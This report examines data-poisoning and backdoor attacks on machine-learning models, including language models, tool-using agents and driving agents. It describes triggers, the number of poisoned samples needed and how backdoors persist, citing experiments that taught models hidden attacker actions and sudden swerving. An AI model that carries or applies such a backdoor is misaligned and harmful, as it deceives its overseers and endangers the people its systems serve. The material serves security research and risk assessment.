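# Data poisoning and physical harm: how feasible is an attack on automated systems through their training data?

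## What data poisoning is and how it could lead to physical harm

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or relabelling training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the finished product, because the developer unknowingly trains the model on the corrupted examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors followed. A poisoned spam filter lets junk mail through, but cars, robot arms, industrial plants and medical systems also use models that learn from data, and a wrong output in those systems can set heavy machinery moving or lead to a patient getting the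 wrong treatment.

### How a model learns from examples

A self-driving car may use a model to read traffic lights. To train it, developers collect thousands of camera images, and people label each one red, yellow or green. A training algorithm feeds each image to the model, compares the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its answers) to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model gives the right answer for most images, including new ones, and the developers test it and put it into cars. Later they may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as reading the lights in a new city. Developers can train a robot arm in much the same way, using demonstrations that pair camera images with the arm's movements, which serve as the labels.

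A model learns to recognize traffic lights from whatever patterns in its training data predict the label, without being given a definition of a traffic light. If every red light in the training images happened to stand beside a hedge, the model would learn to use the hedge as evidence that the light is red. Developers normally try to remove accidental patterns like this by collecting more varied data, but an attacker can poison the data by adding one deliberately.

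### What the attacker may be after

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by three aims. General degradation makes the model perform worse overall. For example, a self-driving car whose model was trained on thousands of wrongly labelled frames could misread lights and signs throughout a city. A targeted attack causes errors only on a few chosen inputs, such as the stop sign at the end of one particular street. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A car with a backdoor could obey every stop sign except those with a yellow sticky note on them.

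Sources differ on whether backdoors are separate from targeted poisoning. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts them as a special kind of targeted poisoning, since both take effect only on specific inputs. Separating them is useful in practice, because after a targeted attack the attacker can wait for a car to drive down the targeted street, while a backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use.

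General degradation is probably the attack least likely to cause an injury, because ordinary testing reveals it. According to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a model damaged in this way is unlikely to end up in production. A mild loss of accuracy, or one confined to conditions that the tests hardly cover, might still go undetected. A backdoored model can get a perfect score on the same tests because the test images do not contain the trigger.

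An attacker can pursue any of these aims with false labels or with labels that look correct. False labels are the cruder method, and a person who checks the dataset can spot a stop sign marked "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the altered examples carry labels that look correct to a human checker. For example, the attacker contributes correctly labelled photographs of speed-limit signs that all bear the same yellow note, and the model learns to associate the note with speed-limit signs. Other versions change the image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to move the model's internal representation of it closer to that of the example the attacker wants misread. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, describes clean-label attacks as stealthier. They are also more realistic when the attacker can't control the labelling. However, clean-label backdoors typically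 need more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

### Attacks and accidents that resemble poisoning

In the best-known attack on self-driving cars, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and misled the model that classified them. This is an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model rather than its training data, so its effect ends when the stickers are removed. A bystander could not tell such a sticker from one that triggers a backdoor planted by poisoning, but the two work for different reasons. An evasion attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has, and the pattern often looks odd, whereas a poisoner creates the weakness through the training data and can choose an everyday object to trigger it.

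Prompt injection does not alter the training data either. The attacker hides instructions in material that a deployed language model reads while it works. Hypothetically, a model steering a warehouse robot might mistake a line of text on a parcel for a command.

False sensor readings are harder to classify, because the same false signal can deceive a system temporarily or, if the system is later retrained on it, poison it. Someone who shines a laser at a car's lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light pulses, may make the car register an obstacle that is not there, but the effect ends when the laser stops. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case where the effect lasts. Some industrial plants use detectors that monitor sensor readings for signs of attack, and operators retrain them on recent readings because a plant's normal behaviour changes over the years. An attacker who imitates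 the readings of corrupted sensors while those readings are being collected can train the detector to accept them, so that the real attack then goes unnoticed.

An attacker may also swap or edit the model file instead of tampering with the training data, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. This can create a backdoor that behaves exactly like one learned from data. The attacker needs access to the file or its supplier, but checking the dataset will not reveal the backdoor.

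Training data can also be flawed by accident, because labellers were tired, a camera was broken, or no footage was collected on snowy roads. These flaws can injure people just as an attack can. Poisoning is deliberate, but intent is not recorded in the dataset, so an investigator who finds 200 mislabelled stop signs after a crash may have trouble telling whether someone mislabelled them on purpose.

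### Three meanings of "physical"

Researchers use "physical" to describe the trigger, the result, or how the poison gets into the data. A paper on a "physical backdoor" may concern only one of these.

An attacker can poison training data physically by staging the scene that the sensors record. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a traffic-light model in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model classified the lights of one town with 99.6% accuracy but managed only 65.5% in a second town, so it needed retraining there. During the retraining, electronic billboards beside some of the lights showed a dog, a cat or a fish, one animal for each colour. The labels were all correct, and nobody edited a file. For the test, the researchers changed which animal appeared with each colour. A model retrained without the attack scored 98.25% in the second town. The poisoned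 model scored 77% with billboards at three of the town's 37 lights, in the same places in training and test, and about 34% with billboards at all 37. These scores are for classifying images, and the experiment did not measure how many of the errors would have sent a car through a red light.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, make the same distinction between "digital" poisoning, which edits a finished dataset, and "physical" poisoning, which happens before the dataset exists. They simulate an attack on a radio receiver that recognises how a signal encodes its data. The attacker marks some of the training signals by pushing a transmitter's amplifier into distortion. They argue that digital poisoning is often impractical, because monitoring may catch the intruder and the owner can restore a clean copy. This is a reasonable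 argument, but their attacker also changes the labels of the marked signals. That is hard to do without the access that the physical method was meant to avoid, a problem that Patel and colleagues' billboards do not have.

A physical trigger is something in front of the sensor. Attackers would use one because triggers designed as changes to a digital image are difficult to deploy in the physical world and fail easily when conditions change, according to *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on traffic signs. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used mud and a traffic cone. The trigger can also be the way other vehicles move around the car, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025). Training on those movements alone made the backdoor go off at the wrong times, so the researchers added counter-examples until only the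 exact manoeuvre activated it.

An attack has a physical effect when it changes what a machine does in the world. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) combines such an effect with a physical trigger. The altered demonstrations link an object at the edge of the workspace to a movement that makes the arm fail its task. Even with a physical trigger, an attacker can poison the data by editing recordings. Poisoning can also cause a crash without a staged scene or a trigger object. If someone edits training files on a server and a car brakes late everywhere as a result, the attack is entirely digital except for the collision.

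### The chain from data to harm

For poisoned data to hurt someone through a backdoor, seven things have to happen.

1. The data get into a dataset that a developer will use.
2. They survive curation, meaning the filtering and checking that come before training.
3. The model learns the intended behaviour from them. In language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate, their share of the dataset.
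4. The behaviour survives later training, such as fine-tuning on clean data.
5. The trigger turns up in use and the sensors register it.
6. The wrong output changes what the machine does. One misread video frame among many correct ones may change nothing.
7. The action gets past the machine's safety systems, such as an independent emergency brake or a limit on the arm's force.

Even then, a person or object must be in the way for physical harm to occur. An attack that degrades the model's overall performance needs no trigger, and a targeted attack needs the attacker's chosen scene to occur instead of a trigger.

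How much of this chain an experiment tests depends on its threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) uses a fairly modest threat model for driving. The attacker slips correctly labelled lidar samples into public datasets, controls only part of the training data, cannot see the victim's model or training settings, and wants the car to misclassify objects. At the other extreme, a white-box attacker is assumed to have access to the model's internals or its training process. When researchers poison their own dataset and train the model themselves, they assume the first two steps and test only the later ones. Those early steps are the ones Vassilev and colleagues have in mind when they call poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world", because the attacker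 needs some control over training.

The chance that every step in an attack succeeds falls quickly as the number of steps grows. As an invented example, if each step had a 50% chance of success, a five-step attack would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) and a seven-step attack about 0.8% (0.5⁷).

The first two steps have been measured for text, but not for driving footage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They posted nothing on live sites and instead inserted text into saved copies of pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Overall, an attempt to place a comment would succeed on about 0.13% of pages.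 Earlier experiments had found that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider within reach of automated commenting. They also measured some of the loss at step four, using poison that made models favour one company over another. After a round of training on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

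Multiplying is legitimate here because each percentage counts only the cases that had passed the step before. Written out for harm, with each step numbered as above, the rule is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2) \times \dots \times P(7 \mid 1, \dots, 6)$$

where the bar means "given that". Multiplying success rates from seven unrelated experiments is a different calculation, and it gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. They are not. More poison makes the behaviour easier to learn and the poison easier to find: Vassilev and colleagues report that cleaning methods work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data. The form of the poison can also decide several steps together. When Graf and colleagues ran their samples through automatic rewriting, a common step in preparing text, it wiped out the poison that consisted of odd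 strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in natural prose. And a developer who does not check incoming data may well be lax about testing and safety limits too, in which case the attack that gets in is also the attack that gets through. If five steps each succeed half the time taken separately, their joint chance can lie anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how they hang together.

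Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A 3% chance per attempt becomes 47% over 20 independent attempts and 96% over 100. But attempts that all face the same obstacle are not independent. Graf and colleagues also tried online advertisements as a carrier and found that the web crawler never saved the main text of the adverts, so placing more of them would not have helped.

Suppose that 100 cars run the same model, and that three of the five 50% steps happen once, at the developer's, while the other two happen separately in each car. Seven times out of eight, the poison fails at the developer's and no car misbehaves. The eighth time, about 25 of the 100 cars do. The chance that at least one car misbehaves is therefore about one in eight, whereas counting the cars as 100 independent attempts would again give 96%. The average is about three cars per attack either way, but with a shared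 model most attacks affect no cars and a few affect about a quarter of the fleet. Withdrawing the model after the first crash would reduce the number of cars affected, provided that someone traced the crash to the model.

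## Laboratory experiments on how much poisoned data is enough

The third of the seven steps between poisoned data and physical harm, in which the model learns the behaviour the attacker intended, is the easiest to study in a laboratory. Researchers can poison their own copy of a dataset and train a model on it. The main dispute is whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the dataset or only a fixed number of examples. If the attacker needs a fixed share, adding clean data means they must insert more poisoned examples. If a fixed number is enough, adding clean data offers little protection and makes the poisoned examples harder to find.

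### Poisoning as two nested problems

The attacker picks the poison, and the victim then trains on it. Written as mathematics, this is one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{B}} A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c \cup D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

The right-hand part describes ordinary training, which searches for the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the smallest total loss on the clean data $D_c$ and the poisoned data $D_p$ together. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces the output $f_\theta(x)$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as that output gets further from the label.

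The left-hand part is the attacker's choice. $\mathcal{B}$ is the attacker's budget, which contains every set of poison he could insert, such as any 250 documents. $A$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal. For a backdoor, it could be the target success rate (the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker chose) minus a penalty for any odd behaviour without the trigger.

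Finding the most effective set of poisoned examples would require training a new model on every candidate set, so attackers take shortcuts. Some use their own model as a stand-in for the victim's and calculate small changes to images that should mislead the victim's model. Others skip the calculation and write examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want.

Dividing the total loss by the number of examples turns the victim's problem into a weighted average, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write as

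$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. In this form it looks as though only the share could matter. If one example in a million is poisoned, its term is a millionth of the total and ought to get lost. For a backdoor that conclusion can be wrong, and a model with a handful of weights is enough to see why.

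### Why the number can matter more than the share

Take a logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn from examples, and let it tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. It estimates the probability $p$ that a sign is a speed-limit sign as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w \cdot x + b + v\,t$$

Here $x$ holds the sign's ordinary features, such as its colour and shape, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights that the model gives them. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the sign has a yellow note on it and 0 if it does not, and $v$ is the weight on the note. The label $y$ is 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "stop". After each training example, the algorithm changes $v$ by

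$$\Delta v = \eta\,(y - p)\,t$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments.

No sign in the clean data has a note, so $t$ is 0 and clean examples don't change $v$, no matter how many there are. The attacker adds stop signs that have a note and the label "speed limit", and each one increases $v$ by $\eta(1-p)$.

Suppose the ordinary features of a stop sign add up to a score of −4, so the model assigns a 1.8% probability to its being a speed-limit sign. With $v$ starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the first poisoned example raises $v$ by 0.098. Later ones add less because the model's error on them shrinks. After about 50 poisoned examples, $v$ reaches 4 and the note begins to outweigh everything else about the sign. After about 150, the model assigns a 90% probability to a stop sign with a note being a speed-limit sign. Fifty poisoned examples raise $v$ to about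 4 whether they make up 5% of a dataset of 1,000 or 0.005% of a dataset of a million.

Changing $v$ doesn't affect how well the model fits the clean signs, so the clean loss in the weighted average is flat in the direction of $v$. It therefore doesn't counteract the poison's term, however small that term is. With endless training, even one poisoned example would be enough, since every pass over the data would push $v$ a little further. Real training stops, so the result depends on how often the model is trained on poisoned examples before then and how large the adjustments are.

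In this example, the poisoned signs also shift $w$ and $b$, because they are stop signs with the wrong label. Clean data still matter because the clean stop signs shift those weights back. With too few clean examples, the model would start to misread stop signs that have no note, and an ordinary test would expose the attack.

General degradation works differently because the clean and poisoned data push the same weights in different directions. If the attacker mislabels 50 stop signs with no notes on them, every correctly labelled stop sign counteracts the poison. If all stop signs look alike to the model, the probability it assigns to the wrong label settles at the share of signs that are mislabelled, which is 5% with 1,000 stop signs and 0.005% with a million. The attacker would have to mislabel more than half of them to change the model's answer.

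Halder and colleagues measured this kind of dilution in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, then compared how well each predicted clean text. The damage $\Delta$ followed a power law in the corrupted share $\varepsilon$, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, so it approaches zero as that share does. They prove that in a smooth model with a well-defined best solution, the exponent $a$ should normally be 2, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which they suggest is due to rare, extreme examples in the data.

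The backdoor example assumes that the trigger is absent from clean data, but a yellow note may not meet that condition because there are other yellow things beside roads. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses the case where clean data do vary in the direction of the trigger. In a linear model, the poisoned share of the data then matters, and an attacker who cuts that share to a hundredth of its original size needs a trigger ten times as strong, and so more visible. In a simple model that can learn a feature of its own, the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong, because the model learns to detect the trigger. In small image classifiers, too, a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoning rate when the networks learned their own features. Counting poisoned examples instead of percentages is therefore most reliable when the trigger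 is rare in clean data and the model is free to learn it.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a much larger test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 language models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from the web. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Most were trained on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power well, and some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion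 tokens.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test for it, the researchers gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

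The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was less than a twentieth as large.

Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study suggest that the 100-document runs came close to working. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the total was 250 or 500. This resembles the logistic regression, where the weight on the note grows steadily but the answer changes only once the weight is large enough. The charts also show that the effect of a "near-constant" number of documents varied somewhat between models. With 250 documents, the smallest model finished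 with an increase of about 240, while the others finished at roughly 400 to 500.

Another possible explanation is that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples offset the greater dilution of the poison in their training data. The runs with half and double the usual data are evidence against this, because they kept model size fixed and the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data, and only the two smaller models.

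In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Success rates were also similar whether they resumed from an early, middle or late point in Pythia's original training, provided that the learning rate was the same. But the attack required more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that the algorithm processes before each adjustment to the model. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive adjustments based on poisoned examples, regardless of how many contribute to each. An attacker whose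 documents are scattered through a web-sized dataset would not run into this problem.

### The same question in fine-tuning

Developers who adapt a ready-made model fine-tune it on far less data than pretraining uses, so fine-tuning experiments are closer to their situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, although that model needed more poisoned examples.

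The attack that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

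The learning rate mattered far more than the clean data. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Smaller adjustments also require more examples in the logistic regression. The number is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training recipe, which an outside attacker usually doesn't know.

### What later training did to the backdoors

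Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in Pythia and Llama. Pythia's German backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been distributed. In Llama, a long enough run of clean fine-tuning after the poison brought the success rate close to zero. In the logistic regression, by contrast, clean examples never change the trigger's weight, so a backdoor would survive any amount of clean training.

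Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by showing the poisoned models German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it to close to zero on Pythia. The developer in this test knew which behaviour to train against, though not the trigger. This knowledge is realistic for harmful requests, which chatbot developers expect, but less realistic for an odd action that nobody has thought of.

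The researchers did not run these tests on the gibberish backdoor, so the figure of 250 documents applies to models that have finished pretraining but have not had the further training that a chatbot or machine controller would normally get. Anthropic also describes the behaviour as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing unsafe code.

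### Harder behaviours and larger numbers

Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested whether poisoned data could make a model take an action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that operates software tools. The poisoned examples were meant to teach the model that, once the computer's date reached a chosen year, it should carry out the user's request and also take a hidden action chosen by the attacker. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed when it worked at least 90% of the time.

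No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend with the poison's share of the data. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the result is weak evidence about very large datasets. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine details like the order of the examples, ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

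Clean data played the same role as in the logistic regression. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 stayed at or below 2%. An attacker who poisons a small fine-tuning dataset therefore has limited room between adding too little poison for the attack to work and adding so much that the attack is exposed.

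Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models' pretraining data and then put the models through a full course of clean training, including safety training and practice at operating a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model run an attacker's command when a request contained a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare string. A request counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rates for a single attempt would be lower.

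Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents, a two-hundredth of the original amount, reduced the rare-string backdoor's success rate from 20% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. That was ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish, yet it barely produced this action. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens throughout, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. The way the poison was written mattered at least as much as the amount. With the same ordinary-text trigger and the same 0.1% poisoning rate, one style of document gave a success rate of 92.7% and another gave 3.2%.

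| Experiment | Triggered behaviour | Poisoned examples | Range of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked | About 40-fold, partly along with model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success | About 100-fold |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Hidden extra action | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 | Fourfold |
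| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, then clean training | Attacker's command, rare trigger | 2,500 gave 1.4%, about 500,000 gave 20% | Not varied |

The experiments differ in their models, recipes and definitions of success, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the behaviour itself. It does show that 250 poisoned documents is a poor rule of thumb for attacks that aim at anything beyond making a model output gibberish.

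Experiments disagree on whether larger models keep more of the effect of poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of a backdoor through clean training, with success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues, whose poison made models favour one company over another, found that larger models kept less of the preference. The difference may arise because their poison had no trigger, and ordinary text and later training can both counteract a general preference in ways that they can't counteract a response to one rare signal. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The preference also grew gradually with the poisoning rate. In the smallest model before fine-tuning, it rose by 3 percentage points at a rate of 0.001%, by 9.5 at 0.01% and by 18.6 at 0.1%.

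For models that process images, there is less evidence on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) found that a backdoor in an object detector became more reliable as the poisoning rate rose, and that this reliability levelled off above 0.9%. However, the researchers changed the rate by changing the number of poisoned images, so either the number or the share could explain the result.

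### When the victim trains differently

An attacker from outside has to guess how the victim will train the model. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) showed that a wrong guess could make the image attacks of the time much less effective. They tested four well-known clean-label poisoning methods, which succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials under conditions close to those of the original papers. They then changed one condition at a time.

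Many of those conditions were unusual. Two of the methods had been tested only on models trained with one particular algorithm, and none of the baseline tests included augmentation, the routine practice of flipping and cropping training images at random. Augmentation lowered one method's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Switching to a more widely used network design lowered a third method's rate from 69% to 18%. When the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used to prepare the poison, three of the four methods had success rates below 20%.

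The researchers then built a common benchmark and added two newer methods. In the fine-tuning test, the strongest method succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's model and 8.5% when the attacker did not. When the victim trained a new model from scratch on the same kind of small photographs, the best method succeeded 26% of the time and no other method reached 3%. Poisoning also worked against some models trained from scratch on a second set of images, where two methods succeeded 44% and 32% of the time.

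These attacks are fragile because they simplify the nested problem by calculating each altered image from one model's internal representation, and another model may represent the same image differently. A plain trigger with a false label doesn't need this calculation. Souly and colleagues used essentially the same documents on models of four sizes, and Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's model or training.

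Some robust poison is easy to spot, such as the gibberish documents, which no human reader would take for normal text. But the more effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues were ordinary prose, so the trade-off between robustness and concealment does not always hold. The 2020 results cannot show how later clean-label attacks perform, but they are a good reason to distrust any success rate from an attacker who knew the victim's setup.

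Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the dataset's size while holding the poisoning rate at 1%. Success rates changed, but in no consistent direction across the methods. Five years before the 250-document experiment, they concluded that a percentage alone cannot describe an attacker's budget.

### From a learned behaviour to a working attack

All of these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, so their results show what a model can learn but not whether an outsider could have delivered the poison. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee that a single poisoned web page would enter a dataset could make the page longer. A low threshold helps only an attacker who can add a few examples but not thousands.

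The triggers are also much cleaner than anything in front of a camera. A phrase in a prompt reaches a language model exactly as typed, whereas a note on a stop sign looks different as distance, angle and light change. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the one image that a targeted attack was meant to get misread, the attack's success rate dropped to 7%, which hints at how much such changes could matter. They also found that a backdoor's success depended strongly on the size of the trigger patch, which would grow in a camera's view as the car approached.

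The target success rate in these tests counts a model's outputs, and none of the experiments connected a model to a machine that moves. Even a perfect rate therefore doesn't show that an attack would cause physical harm. If a model produced gibberish instead of a steering command, a controller might reject it and stop the machine safely. A well-formed but wrong command would be more dangerous.

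## Simulated driving with poisoned models

A driving simulator lets researchers put a poisoned model in control of a car without endangering anyone. The model steers based on an image of the simulated scene, the car moves, and the model then receives an image from the car's new position. This is a closed-loop test because the model's outputs affect its later inputs. A test on stored images is open-loop, since the model's outputs have no effect on the next image.

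### Why error counts are not enough

A car that travels at 72 km/h and processes ten camera frames a second covers two metres between frames. Suppose it needs 25 metres to stop and an obstacle is 60 metres ahead. If the model misses the obstacle in one frame, the car brakes two metres late and still stops well short of it, but after 18 consecutive misses, which take less than two seconds, the car can no longer stop in time. An error count on stored images would be the same whether those 18 misses came in a row or were scattered over 18 drives.

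Small steering errors can also build up. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares tests on stored images with tests in simulated driving, using three unpoisoned steering models. It reports that one model passed the stored-image test in 75 of 90 scenarios but failed in 57 of those 75 when it drove the simulated car. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

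A closed loop can also make an attack look weaker, because the car can recover. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that does not involve poisoning. It uses false data to mislead cars that share what their sensors detect. The researchers first measured the attack's effect on recorded drives, where the targeted car could not react, and then repeated it in the CARLA simulator. In the simulator, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads, but delayed the car's braking for a stopped vehicle in only 4 of 10 cases.

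Many poisoning experiments do not include simulated driving. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, measures how often a trigger changes a model's written answers to questions about stored road scenes, so a wrong answer has no effect on a car's movement.

### Passing cars as the trigger

The closed-loop experiment in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* used the movements of two other cars as the trigger. In the simplest version, they passed the victim car at the same moment, one on each side. In the second, one car passed while the other overtook, and in the third, one braked while the other overtook. The victim was meant to respond with a sudden left turn or sudden braking.

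The researchers trained the victims by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed log of past drives. Each entry in the log contains a situation $s_t$, the action $a_t$ that the driver took, and a reward $r_t$, a score for how well the drive was going. The agent learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward. To poison the log, the researchers recorded drives in which the two cars carried out the manoeuvre, then changed the victim's action and reward:

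$$(s_t, a_t, r_t) \to (s_t, a'_t, r'_t)$$

Here $a'_t$ is the sudden turn or braking, and $r'_t$ is a reward high enough to make that action attractive. The poisoning rate was 10%. In the threat model, the attacker works for a company that labels driving data, so he can edit the whole dataset but cannot control training.

For every poisoned drive, the researchers also added a counter-example to stop the backdoor from activating at the wrong times. Each counter-example showed a manoeuvre similar to the trigger, such as a single car passing, followed by normal driving. Agents trained without counter-examples failed to reach their destination in 78% to 100% of drives that contained a similar manoeuvre, compared with 0% to 13% for agents trained with them. An attacker who wants this precision has to plant about twice as much data as the poisoning rate indicates.

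The researchers tested five kinds of agent in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, over 100 drives per setting. The table gives the percentage of drives in which the poisoned agent failed to reach its destination, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Training method | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all logged drives | 90 / 33 | 71 / 45 | 31 / 35 |
| Imitation of low-risk drives only | 92 / 35 | 73 / 48 | 71 / 36 |
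| BCQ, which stays close to logged actions | 69 / 0 | 83 / 28 | 78 / 37 |
| CDT, designed for safer driving | 73 / 15 | 69 / 32 | 65 / 34 |
| CoptiDICE, the strongest driver | 100 / 0 | 100 / 15 | 100 / 33 |

The agent that drove best was also the easiest for an attacker to control. On hard roads, the agent that imitated all drives failed no more often with the trigger than without it, but the trigger made it stray much further from a clean agent's path. Selecting low-risk drives did not exclude the poisoned ones, because they were short and scored as low-risk.

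Without a trigger, neither the clean nor the poisoned CoptiDICE agents ever failed on easy roads. On hard roads, the clean agent failed in 18% of drives and the poisoned ones in 21% to 33%. The more complicated trigger manoeuvres were harder to teach. When one car braked and the other overtook, poisoned CoptiDICE failed in 90% of drives on easy roads but only 56% on hard ones.

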